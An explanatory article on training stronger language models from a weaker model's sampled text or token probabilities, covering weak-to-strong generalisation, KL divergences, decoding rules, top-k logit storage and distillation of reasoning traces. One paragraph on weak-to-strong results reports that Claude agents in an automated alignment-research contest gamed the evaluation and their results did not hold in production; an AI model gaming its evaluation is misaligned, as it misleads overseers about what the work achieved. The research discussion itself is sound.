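# Training a stronger language model on a weaker model's text or on its token probabilities

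## What are the two ways a weak model can supervise a stronger one?

A weak model can supervise a stronger one (the student) with text or with probabilities. In text supervision, the weak model writes text and the student learns to reproduce it. In logit supervision, the weak model gives its probability for each possible next piece of text, and the student learns to match those probabilities. Machine-learning researchers call training one model to imitate another knowledge distillation. For most of its history, the teacher was the larger model, because the goal was a small, cheap model that behaved like a big one. Since 2023, a growing body of work has used weak models to supervise stronger ones.

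People want weak models to supervise stronger ones for two reasons. The first is safety, because humans may someday have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can test a version of that today by having a weak model supervise a strong one. The second is cost. Training a small model to reason well is cheap compared with repeating the same training on every large successor, so developers would like to transfer the gains to the larger models.

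### How a language model picks the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each step, the model takes a prefix (the prompt plus any tokens it has written so far) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The capital of France is". Suppose, for simplicity, that only three tokens could follow it: "Paris" with a logit of 3, "Lyon" with 1 and "a" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

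Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax is applied. At a temperature of 2 the same three tokens get 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%, and at 0.5 they get 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. The model writes text by sampling one token at random according to the probabilities, appending it to the prefix, and repeating. A sample that reads "Paris" doesn't show that "Lyon" had a probability of 11.4%. Recovering that figure from text alone would take many samples from the same prefix.

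Fine-tuning on text means continuing to train an already trained model on a chosen set of documents. At each position, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the token that comes next in the document. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next token is "Paris", the penalty is about 0.17 for a student that assigned it 84.4% and about 3.17 for one that assigned it 4.2%. The calculation is the same whether a human or another model wrote the documents.

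### The experiment that set the terms

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the field its standard design. The authors, all at OpenAI, worked with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family and proceeded in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for some task, then have it label a fresh set of examples. It will get some of them wrong.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those flawed labels.
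3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

The measure that goes with the design is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

```
PGR = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)
```

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that only matches its supervisor gets 0. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. If the weak model scores 85% and the ceiling is 90%, a student at 87.5% also gets 0.5, with a gain of only 2.5 points.

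On a set of 22 language-classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's level typically recovered about half the performance gap. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

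Other experiments have reproduced the basic effect. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used a half-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. More recently, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described a contest on a chat dataset in which two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days and a team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The 0.97 calls for caution because Anthropic also reported, in its technical account, that the agents gamed the evaluation in ways nobody had anticipated, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results disappeared in production.

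It is odd that a student trained this way can outperform the weak model, because the training objective rewards imitation, and a perfect imitation would include every mistake and score a PGR of exactly zero. Burns and colleagues say that plain fine-tuning on unlimited weak labels should end in perfect imitation. They explain the better outcome by arguing that a strong model has already learned a good representation of the task in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do. EleutherAI gives a Bayesian version of this explanation: the labels are better evidence for the weak model's habits than for the truth, but the student starts with a strong prior on the truth. Under both explanations, success depends on the student imitating its supervisor imperfectly, though students do copy some of the errors.

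A weak model's token probabilities carry more information about it than a sample of its text does. More information usually helps a learner, but here it could also lead the stronger model to copy the weak one more closely than anyone wants.

The original experiment used both formats but cannot settle the matter, because it used them on different tasks. For the classification tasks, the supervisor supplied soft labels, which are its probabilities for the two possible answers. For chess, it supplied a single move, sampled at temperature zero. Any difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from the task, the format or both.

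### Who writes the prefixes, and what the student must match

"Text versus logits" combines two separate choices. The first is whether people, the weak model, or the student itself writes the prefixes on which the student trains. The second is whether the student's target at each position is one token or a whole distribution over tokens.

| Who writes the prefixes | Target: one token | Target: a distribution |
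|---|---|---|
| People (a fixed corpus or prompt) | Ordinary fine-tuning on human text; or a single label from the weak model | Logit matching on fixed human text |
| The weak model | Fine-tuning on weak text, including sequence-level distillation | Logit matching on the weak model's own text |
| The student | The weak model scores only the token the student drew | On-policy distillation with all, or the likeliest, tokens |

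Text supervision in the usual sense is in the middle row on the left. Its best-known variety is sequence-level distillation, which trains the student on the supervising model's whole outputs, often just the single most probable one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this method to 2016 work by Kim and Rush.

The right-hand column is logit supervision. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) is a clear example of its top row. The student is trained on ordinary web text. At each position it has two targets for the same prefix, the actual next token and the teacher's full distribution, and a mixing coefficient sets the weight of each. Fang and colleagues use an image classifier to show what a distribution adds. The label for a picture is just "cat", but a teacher might assign 72% to cat, 20% to fox, 6% to dog and 2% to rabbit, from which the student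 learns that this cat looks a good deal like a fox.

In on-policy distillation (the bottom row), the student writes an answer and the weak model supplies its probabilities at each token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, for large teachers and small students, to fix a mismatch between training and use. A student that trains only on someone else's text never trains on prefixes that contain its own errors. If it makes an early error in real use, it must continue from a kind of text it has not trained on, and later errors can accumulate. When the student writes the training text, it also gets the teacher's probabilities after its own errors. The framework also allows a mix of text written by the student and text from a fixed dataset.

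The "target" in the bottom-left cell is really a score. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) note in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that on-policy distillation can be run as reinforcement learning, where the reward for each token the student drew is the logarithm of the ratio of the weak model's probability to the student's. They report that this differs negligibly in practice from matching the distributions directly, so the two columns are less distinct in the last row than in the others.

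The methods in the table also have different practical requirements. Fine-tuning on weak text requires only the text, which can be generated once and reused. Matching distributions requires the weak model's probabilities and a shared vocabulary. On-policy distillation also requires the student to write new text throughout training.

### Cross-entropy, forward KL and reverse KL

There is a third choice inside the right-hand column, namely how to measure the distance between two distributions. Write *s* for the prefix, *w* for the weak model's probabilities, *p* for the student's, *y* for the next token in the training text, and let *v* run over the vocabulary. The penalties at one position are:

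```
cross-entropy = −log p(y|s)
forward KL    = Σ_v  w(v|s) · log[ w(v|s) / p(v|s) ]
reverse KL    = Σ_v  p(v|s) · log[ p(v|s) / w(v|s) ]
```

Cross-entropy, in this one-token form, penalises the student for giving a low probability to the token in the text, regardless of how the student divides the remaining probability among other tokens. Forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages over the weak model's probabilities, so it penalises the student for giving a low probability to any token that is likely under the weak model. Reverse KL averages over the student's probabilities, so it penalises the student for giving a high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the weak model. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) points out, reverse KL ignores likely alternatives that the student never generates.

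Forward and reverse KL can rank the same two students differently. Suppose the weak model assigns probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% to three tokens. One student puts almost all its probability on the first token (98%, 1%, 1%), and a second divides it nearly evenly (34%, 33%, 33%). Under forward KL, the first student's loss is 1.57 and the second's is 0.35. Under reverse KL, the first student's loss is 0.62 and the second's is 0.89. Forward KL favours a student that covers every plausible option, even if it also gives some probability to nonsense, whereas reverse KL favours one that settles on a single plausible option.

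Researchers usually pair forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) explains why. If the KL is estimated from a single sampled token, a token from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of forward KL and a token from the student gives one of reverse KL, so the choice of which model samples the token fixes the direction. With the full distribution, either direction can be used with either model's text. Agarwal and colleagues defined their on-policy loss with forward KL, while the recent weak-to-strong papers mostly use reverse KL. When a paper compares "on-policy distillation" with "fine-tuning on teacher text", the model that wrote the prefixes, the kind of target and the direction of the KL may all differ, and any of these could explain a difference in results.

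### What "weak" means

A supervisor can be "weak" in at least three senses. It can be smaller than its student, have had less training, or score lower on the task at hand. Lu and Liu distinguish these senses and show that they need not agree. One of their models, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, while a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 50 billion. They compared perplexity on held-out text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text, so lower is better. The smaller model scored slightly better, with 10.2 against 10.3.

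In Burns and colleagues' setup, the supervisor is smaller than the model it supervises, has had far less pretraining, and scores below the ceiling. But only the supervisor has been trained on correct labels for the task.

A teacher that is weak in the sense of being smaller can score far higher than its student if only the teacher has been trained with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers, an automatic check marks them right or wrong, and the training makes the right ones more likely. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The weak teacher has 4 billion parameters, and its average score on four sets of competition mathematics is 14.9% before reinforcement learning and 48.8% after it. The "strong" student has 8 billion parameters but has not had that training, and it averages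 17.0%, almost 32 points below its teacher.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) test both kinds of case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. After reinforcement learning, their 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scores 51.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. This is below the starting scores of two of its students (56.7% and 72.5%) and above that of a third (48.3%). A second teacher scores 72.5%, well above both of its students, and they state that they do not intend this as a strict weak-to-strong comparison.

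What counts as success depends on which sense applies. If the supervisor scores lower than the student could, success means the student outscores the supervisor, and PGR measures how far past the supervisor it goes. If the supervisor is a small model that scores much higher than the student on the task before training, the student can gain thirty points by imitating it and still score lower. To interpret either kind of result, a reader therefore needs both the supervisor's score and the student's score before training.

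## When does sampled text teach the same thing as token probabilities?

Sampled text can teach the student the same thing as token probabilities, but with more noise. If the weak model samples at temperature 1 from its whole vocabulary, fine-tuning on that text gives, on average, the same gradient as minimizing forward KL to the weak model's probabilities at the same prefixes. This equivalence depends on how the text is sampled, and many common ways of generating training text break it.

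### The identity for a single token

At each position in a text, training follows a gradient, which is a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. Each number is the rate at which the penalty rises as that token's logit rises. Training pushes the logits the opposite way, so a token with a negative number becomes more likely.

The cross-entropy penalty is −log *p*(*y*|*s*), where *y* is the token in the text. Because of softmax, log *p*(*y*|*s*) is the logit of *y* minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the logit of a token *v* is therefore *p*(*v*|*s*), minus 1 if *v* is the token in the text. If the weak model sampled *y* from its own probabilities, *y* is *v* with probability *w*(*v*|*s*), so the average derivative is *p*(*v*|*s*) − *w*(*v*|*s*).

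Forward KL leads to the same place. It is the average of log *w* − log *p* under the weak model's probabilities. The log *w* part doesn't depend on the student, so it has no gradient, and what remains is cross-entropy averaged over the weak model's tokens. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) derives the result directly. With *z*(*v*) for the student's logit, and 1[*v* = *y*] equal to 1 if *v* is the token in the text and 0 otherwise:

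```
gradient of cross-entropy at z(v)   = p(v|s) − 1[v = y]
its average when y is drawn from w  = p(v|s) − w(v|s)
gradient of forward KL at z(v)      = p(v|s) − w(v|s)
```

Suppose the weak model gives 0.6 to a wrong token, 0.3 to the right one and 0.1 to a third, while the student gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The forward-KL gradient is (−0.4, 0.4, 0), which makes the wrong token more likely and the right one less likely. Text supplies one of three gradients instead, depending on the draw:

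| Token the weak model draws | How often | Gradient (wrong, right, third) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) |
| Right | 30% | (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) |
| Third | 10% | (0.2, 0.7, −0.9) |

Weighting each gradient by how often it occurs gives an average of 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.4 for the wrong token. The average is 0.4 for the right token and 0 for the third, and these three values are the forward-KL gradient. Three draws out of ten make the right token more likely, but the average update makes it less likely. Neither the text nor the probabilities indicate which token is right.

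The average gradients also agree for every parameter in the student. The parameters affect the penalty only through the logits, and converting gradients for the logits into gradients for the parameters works the same way whichever token the weak model drew.

Sampled text and token probabilities don't teach the same thing under reverse KL, whose gradient in this example is (−0.29, 0.33, −0.04). *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation* shows that a token's reverse-KL gradient shrinks to zero as the student's probability for that token does. Fine-tuning on text that contains the token still makes it more likely.

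### How much noise text adds

The amount of noise depends only on the weak model's distribution. The variances of the three numbers in the gradient add up to 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. The square root, 0.73, is the typical distance between the gradient from one draw and the average gradient, and it is larger than the average gradient's length, 0.57. Averaging 100 draws from the same prefix reduces the typical distance to 0.07.

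If the weak model gave its three tokens 98%, 1% and 1%, the variance would be only 0.04. Sampled text and token probabilities therefore provide nearly the same signal where the weak model is close to certain, and differ most where it spreads its probability over several tokens.

Less noise helps only if the teacher's probabilities are worth learning. Fang and colleagues describe a 2021 analysis by Menon and colleagues, which found that soft labels help because they vary less than single labels. It also found that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which isn't necessarily the most accurate teacher. In the example, the weak model's probabilities are far from the true ones. Its sampled text has the same bias towards the wrong token, and the probabilities convey that bias with less noise.

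Piskorz and colleagues tested whether sampling noise changes the outcome of training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter student on an arithmetic task, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher already trained on it. In one version, they replaced the full distributions with a single draw at each position, from the teacher for forward KL and from the student for reverse KL. This did not change their main conclusions that forward KL reaches higher accuracy than reverse KL and depends less on which model wrote the prefixes. But the teacher was larger and better at the task than the student, and the runs lasted only 150 steps, so the test provides little evidence about weak supervisors.

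Sampled text and token probabilities can give the same average gradient and still change the model differently. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, so noisier gradients with the same average tend to produce smaller steps. Many training programs also clip gradients, shrinking any that exceed a set length, which changes the average because shorter gradients are left alone. Large batches reduce both effects by averaging out much of the noise before the update.

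### From one token to a whole text

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the prefix. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the KL between two models' distributions over whole texts splits into a sum over positions. Write *W* and *P* for the weak model's and the student's distributions over whole texts, and *s*ₜ for the prefix at position *t*:

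```
KL(W ‖ P) = average over texts drawn from W of
            Σ_t  KL( w(·|s_t) ‖ p(·|s_t) )
```

Fine-tuning on texts sampled from the weak model gives, on average, the gradient of the left-hand side. Matching the weak model's full distributions along those same texts gives the gradient of the right-hand side. The two gradients are equal even though each sampled token is both a target and part of every later prefix.

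The identity holds only if the weak model writes the prefixes in both cases. It doesn't apply when the student matches the weak model's probabilities on human text, because the student is then trained at different prefixes than when it is fine-tuned on the weak model's text.

Keeping the weak model fixed also matters, because then the distribution of prefixes doesn't change as the student learns. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching formula for reverse KL, where the student writes the texts, so every update also changes which prefixes come up. Piskorz and colleagues note that the usual method ignores this effect, so its updates generally aren't the full gradient of the whole-text reverse KL.

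Training on full distributions removes the noise from sampling the next token, but not from sampling the prefixes. Even with complete probabilities at every step, a student trained on one text per prompt gets only one of a huge number of possible texts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes an estimator of reverse KL that samples the prefixes and calculates exactly over next tokens. This estimator is unbiased and has provably lower variance than one that also samples the next token.

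### What decoding rules and filters do to the target

A decoding rule is the procedure for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Top-*p* sampling, for example, keeps the likeliest tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Any rule other than plain sampling at temperature 1 changes how often each token appears in the text, and therefore changes what the student learns to imitate. For the same weak model and student as before:

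| How the text is produced | Target (wrong, right, third) | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, whole vocabulary | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (−0.40, 0.40, 0.00) |
| Temperature 0.5 | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) | (−0.58, 0.50, 0.08) |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-*p* of 0.8 | (0.73, 0.27, 0.00) | (−0.53, 0.43, 0.10) |
| Greedy decoding | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | (−0.80, 0.70, 0.10) |
| Temperature 1, keeping only right answers | (0.00, 1.00, 0.00) | (0.20, −0.30, 0.10) |

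Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the wrong token's probability from 60% to 78%. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token, so a student that fully fits greedy text gives it a probability of 100% and is more confident in the error than its supervisor was.

The same sharpening helps when the weak model's most likely token is right. If the 60% had been on the right answer, sampling would have put errors into 40% of the training targets and greedy decoding into none. So a low temperature removes the weak model's occasional errors but makes errors that are its most likely output more frequent.

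In a longer text, the decoding rule also determines which prefixes the student trains on. In ordinary fine-tuning on text, it changes both the prefixes and the target at a given prefix. Piskorz and colleagues separated these effects in an experiment on mathematics problems. They generated the text at temperature 0.7 with a top-*p* of 0.8 but calculated the training targets from the models' probabilities at temperature 1, so the decoding rule could change the prefixes but not the target at a given prefix.

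Filtering for correct answers changes the target altogether. In the example it reverses the signs of the gradient for the wrong and right tokens, so training now makes the right one more likely. The improvement comes from whatever checked the answers, since the weak model's own probabilities still favour the wrong token. (In longer solutions a correct final answer can also follow faulty steps.)

### Sequence-level distillation in machine translation

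The comparison between text and probabilities goes back to *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016). Kim and Rush wanted to compress large translation models, so their teachers were larger than their students and translated better. All the models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. For English to German, the teacher had 221 million parameters, the main student had 84 million, and the training data contained 4 million sentences.

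They compared two methods. Word-level distillation gave the student the human translation up to each word and trained it, with equal weight, to match the teacher's distribution over the next word and to predict the word the human translator had used. Sequence-level distillation trained the student only on the teacher's translations. A 2026 survey, *KD4MT*, notes that researchers also call these soft and hard distillation.

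Kim and Rush generated the teacher's translations by beam search, which extends several candidates in parallel (five in their case) and keeps the most probable. They started from the whole-text forward KL, which they couldn't calculate because the number of possible translations grows exponentially with length. They therefore replaced the teacher's distribution with its single most probable translation, as approximated by beam search. They noted that they could have sampled from the teacher instead, but the most probable translation worked well in practice.

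They scored the results with BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation overlaps with a human one:

| English to German | BLEU, greedy decoding | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Student trained on human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Student with word-level distillation | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 |
| Student with sequence-level distillation | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 |

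The sequence-level student gained 4.2 points under greedy decoding and passed the teacher's greedy score. The teacher had used beam search to write the training text, so the student learned to produce with greedy decoding what the teacher could produce only with beam search. When both models used beam search, the teacher scored half a point higher.

The student trained on the teacher's text became much worse at predicting human translations, as measured by perplexity, even though its own translations improved. Kim and Rush also measured how much of a model's total probability falls on its own greedy translation. It was 0.9% for the student trained on human translations, 1.3% for the teacher and 16.9% for the student trained on the teacher's text. This is the same sharpening as in the three-token example, but over whole sentences. Kim and Rush suggest that it helps a small model because the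 model no longer uses its limited capacity on every possible translation.

On a much smaller Thai-to-English dataset, sequence-level distillation scored higher than word-level distillation with greedy decoding (12.8 against 11.8) and slightly lower with beam search (13.4 against 13.6). Combining the two methods scored 13.7 with greedy decoding and 14.2 with beam search, which suggests that the student learned something different from each.

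For each sentence, they also took the teacher's 35 candidate translations from a wider beam search and kept the one closest to the human translation. Fine-tuning the teacher itself on these translations raised its greedy score from 17.7 to 19.6. The teacher had written all the candidates, so the new information came from the human translations used to choose among them.

These results don't show that text is a better signal than probabilities, because the two methods used different prefixes (human translations and the teacher's translations) and the text came from beam search rather than sampling. The explanation about limited capacity may also not apply to a student larger than its supervisor.

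### One sample per prompt, and when training stops

So far the comparison has been between average gradients, but a real dataset contains a limited number of samples. In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2023) prove that a student that fits such a dataset completely gives each token a probability equal to its share of the samples at that prompt. With 100 samples per prompt, these shares will be close to the weak model's probabilities, but with only one, the student gives 100% to the sampled token.

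Suppose a weak model assigns 60% to the wrong token, 30% to the right token and 10% to a third token at each of 100 different prompts, and one token is sampled per prompt. A student that memorises the samples will be certain of the wrong token at about 60 prompts and of the right one at about 30. A student that fits the full distributions will rank the wrong token first at all 100. Under greedy decoding, training on the noisier sampled text therefore gives more correct answers on these prompts, but only because the student memorised some samples that happened to be right.

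Students usually generalise between similar prompts. If the 100 prompts look alike, early training shifts the student's predictions on all of them together, so one draw from each works much like 100 draws from a single prompt. The student then learns roughly 60%, 30% and 10% for every prompt. Memorising the individual draws takes further training and enough capacity. This generalisation matters for long texts, because two samples soon diverge and almost every prefix occurs only once.

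Zhao and Zhu also calculate how quickly the student approaches the teacher in the worst case. Let *S* be the number of prompts, *A* the number of possible tokens and *n* the number of samples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error shrinks as √(*SA*/*n*) with text alone and as *S*/*n* with full token probabilities. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples with text but only twice as many with probabilities, and with probabilities the error no longer grows with vocabulary size. The theory assumes that the student learns each prompt separately, without generalising between them. It also measures the student's distance from the teacher, not from the truth, so a student trained on a weak teacher's probabilities also copies the teacher's errors faster.

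An intermediate format is text with the weak model's probability for each token it drew, which an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 interface supplied. These probabilities can improve the rate to *SA*/*n*. Multiplying each token's penalty by its probability gives the wrong answer however much data there is, because likely tokens both appear more often and carry more weight. The student converges to the squared and rescaled probabilities, which are the weak model's distribution at temperature 0.5. Zhao and Zhu get the faster rate with a different penalty, based on squared differences between logits.

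Stopping early also matters when training on full distributions. Suppose the earlier student, which starts with 20% on the wrong token, 70% on the right one and 10% on the third, subtracts the whole forward-KL gradient from its logits at each update. (Real updates are far smaller.) After one update, it gives the wrong token 34% and the right one 54%, so it still prefers the right token. After two, it gives them 45% and 43%, and now prefers the wrong one. With greedy text, it prefers the wrong token after a single update, at 50% to 39%. Burns and colleagues point out that unlimited weak labels should lead to perfect imitation, but a student that stops earlier can keep some of what it knew.

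### Keeping only the top-*k* logits

In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate that storing every token probability for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of open models. The usual way to save space is to store only the *k* most likely tokens at each position. This choice of *k* tokens minimizes the total error at a single position, but the error is always in the same direction, so more data doesn't average it out.

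Suppose the weak model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.6, the right one 0.3 and a third 0.1, but only the first two probabilities are stored. Anshumann and colleagues show that the forward-KL gradient for each token is then the student's probability times the total stored probability, minus the stored probability for that token. If the student's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the gradient is (−0.42, 0.33, 0.09), whereas storing all three would give (−0.4, 0.4, 0). The gradient reaches zero only when the student's probabilities are 67%, 33% and 0%, so the student learns probabilities that are too high for the stored tokens and zero for all others. When only the top token is stored (*k* = 1), the target is the same as with greedy decoding.

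They tested the effect by training students with 300 million parameters on web text, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. A larger teacher makes this the reverse of weak supervision, but the argument about bias doesn't depend on which model is larger. Calibration error in the table is the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and the last column gives the angle between each method's gradient and the gradient from full distributions:

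| Signal at each position | Loss on web text | Calibration error | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual next token only | 2.81 | 0.4–1.2% | not reported |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 4.7% | 58° |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 2.2% | 48° |
| Top 300 tokens | 2.76 | 1.5% | 30° |
| About 12 randomly drawn tokens | 2.75 | 0.8% | 4° |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% | 0° |

A student trained on only the teacher's top 12 tokens predicted text worse than one trained without a teacher. Training on 12 randomly drawn tokens instead worked as well as training on the full distribution.

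The random method is closely related to sampled text. At each position, Anshumann and colleagues draw 50 tokens from the teacher's probabilities, usually with many repeats, and store how often each one came up, which gives a target such as 31/50, 14/50 and 5/50. Text would give the same kind of target if the teacher could write 50 alternative next tokens at every prefix, and the target is unbiased for the same reason sampled text is. In the three-token example, 50 draws reduce the typical error from 0.73 to 0.10. A rare token is missing from most stored targets but appears in enough of them that its average share is correct.

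Sampling at another temperature can be unbiased too, if each drawn token is weighted by its true probability divided by its probability of being drawn. In their tests, temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 worked about equally well with these weights, while drawing uniformly from the vocabulary was so noisy that training failed. Weighting can't remove the bias from greedy decoding or a top-*k* cut, because some tokens can never be drawn.

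Another repair adds one artificial token that stands for everything outside the top *k*. The kept tokens then get exactly the right gradient, but the student learns nothing about how to divide the remaining probability among the other tokens. With 50 tokens, this closed 59% of the gap in loss between training without a teacher and training on full distributions. Truncation also causes problems for reverse KL. *ResOPD* (2026) shows that rescaling both models' probabilities over only the kept tokens leaves the student's logits for all the other tokens without a gradient.

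A biased target can still be useful. In a larger run, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, the top-12 student again predicted text worse than the student without a teacher (2.50 against 2.37), but it scored higher on language-understanding tasks (56.6 against 55.6). The student with randomly drawn tokens did better than both on both measures (2.35 and 57.5).

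## What does a stronger model learn from a weak model's written solutions?

A stronger model seems to learn mainly how to set out a long solution, while supplying much of the mathematics itself. This would explain why stronger models often improve when trained on a smaller model's solutions, and why some improve even when every solution ends in a wrong answer. But other flawed solutions make the stronger model worse. The usual safeguard is to keep only solutions with the right final answer, which doesn't remove those that reach it through bad reasoning.

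These solutions are reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers. Training on them is ordinary text supervision.

### Small teachers and larger students

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, used weak models from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Another group had already trained these models with reinforcement learning on problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The students were larger Qwen2.5 models without that training, with 7 (in a version specialised for mathematics), 14 and 32 billion parameters.

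Every weak teacher was smaller than its student, but not all of them scored lower than the student did before training. Across five tests, the 14-billion-parameter teacher averaged 54.7%, compared with 38.9% for its 32-billion student. The 1.5-billion teacher averaged 30.9%, about the same as its 7-billion student (30.7%) but lower than its 14-billion (35.9%) and 32-billion (38.9%) students. The 0.5-billion teacher averaged 21.3%, well below the 7-billion student.

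Each teacher wrote one solution per training problem by greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned students on all the solutions, on only those with the right final answer, or on only those with a wrong one. As a ceiling, they used versions of the students that the other group had trained with reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion student, the percentages of correct answers on four of the tests were:

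| Model | MATH | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 0.5 billion | 32.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 22.5 |
| Teacher, 1.5 billion | 59.0 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 |
| Student before training | 60.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Student, all 0.5-billion traces | 52.0 | 16.3 | 26.8 | 35.0 |
| Student, correct 0.5-billion traces | 69.2 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 42.5 |
| Student, all 1.5-billion traces | 71.2 | 34.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
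| Student, correct 1.5-billion traces | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.7 | 62.5 |
| Student, reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 42.4 | 38.2 | 57.5 |

With the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored well above both its teacher and its own starting score on all four tests. Training on the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher's unchecked traces lowered the student's score on three of them. Keeping only that teacher's correct traces turned an 8-point loss on MATH into a 9-point gain.

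The student's apparent win over reinforcement learning in the AMC column warrants some caution, because it is a difference of two questions on a 40-question test that each model took once.

Whether the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning mattered more than its size. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 71.2% on MATH with traces from the 1.5-billion teacher, but only 67.2% with traces from a 32-billion teacher without reinforcement learning, even though the larger teacher scored much higher on AMC questions (42.5% against 27.5%). Yuan and colleagues conclude that explicit step-by-step reasoning by the teacher matters more than the teacher's size or accuracy. They also found that larger teachers brought quickly diminishing returns. For the 32-billion student, replacing the 1.5-billion teacher with a 7-billion one improved the MATH score by 11.4%, and moving to a 32-billion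 teacher added only 0.4%.

### What "94% of the gains" means

The abstract states that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning. The figure is a PGR whose ceiling is the student trained with reinforcement learning. For the 1.5-billion teacher's correct traces on MATH, it is:

```
(79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 94.3%
```

This result comes from one pair of models on one test, using only correct traces. With all the traces, the same pair recovered 57.5%.

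The formula also measures the gain from the weak model's score rather than the student's starting score. That makes little difference here, because the two models began about a point apart, but with the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher it hides a loss. Training on that teacher's unchecked traces lowered the student's MATH score from 60.2% to 52.0%. The formula still gives 41%, because 52.0% is above the teacher's own score. Measured from the student's starting score, the share of the gain is −41%.

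The ratio of gap recovered becomes unstable when the teacher already scores near the ceiling. Trained on traces from the 14-billion-parameter teacher, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 83.6% on MATH, 3 points above its teacher. With reinforcement learning, the same student scored only 1.6 points above that teacher, so the gap recovered is 3/1.6, or 187.5%.

The 94% also doesn't measure what a student can learn from weak supervision alone, because selecting the correct traces requires an answer key, as did the teacher's reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues report that training on the correct traces took one twenty-fifth of the time of reinforcement learning, but they took their teachers from a public collection, so the saving applies to someone who already has a suitable teacher. Park and colleagues later retested the correct-only method with newer Qwen3 models, and it averaged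 48.6 against 45.7 for on-policy distillation.

### When wrong solutions help and when they hurt

Training on nothing but wrong solutions raised the students' average scores by 13 to 17 points:

| Student (teacher) | Before | All traces | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (1.5 billion) | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 14 billion (7 billion) | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
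| 32 billion (14 billion) | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

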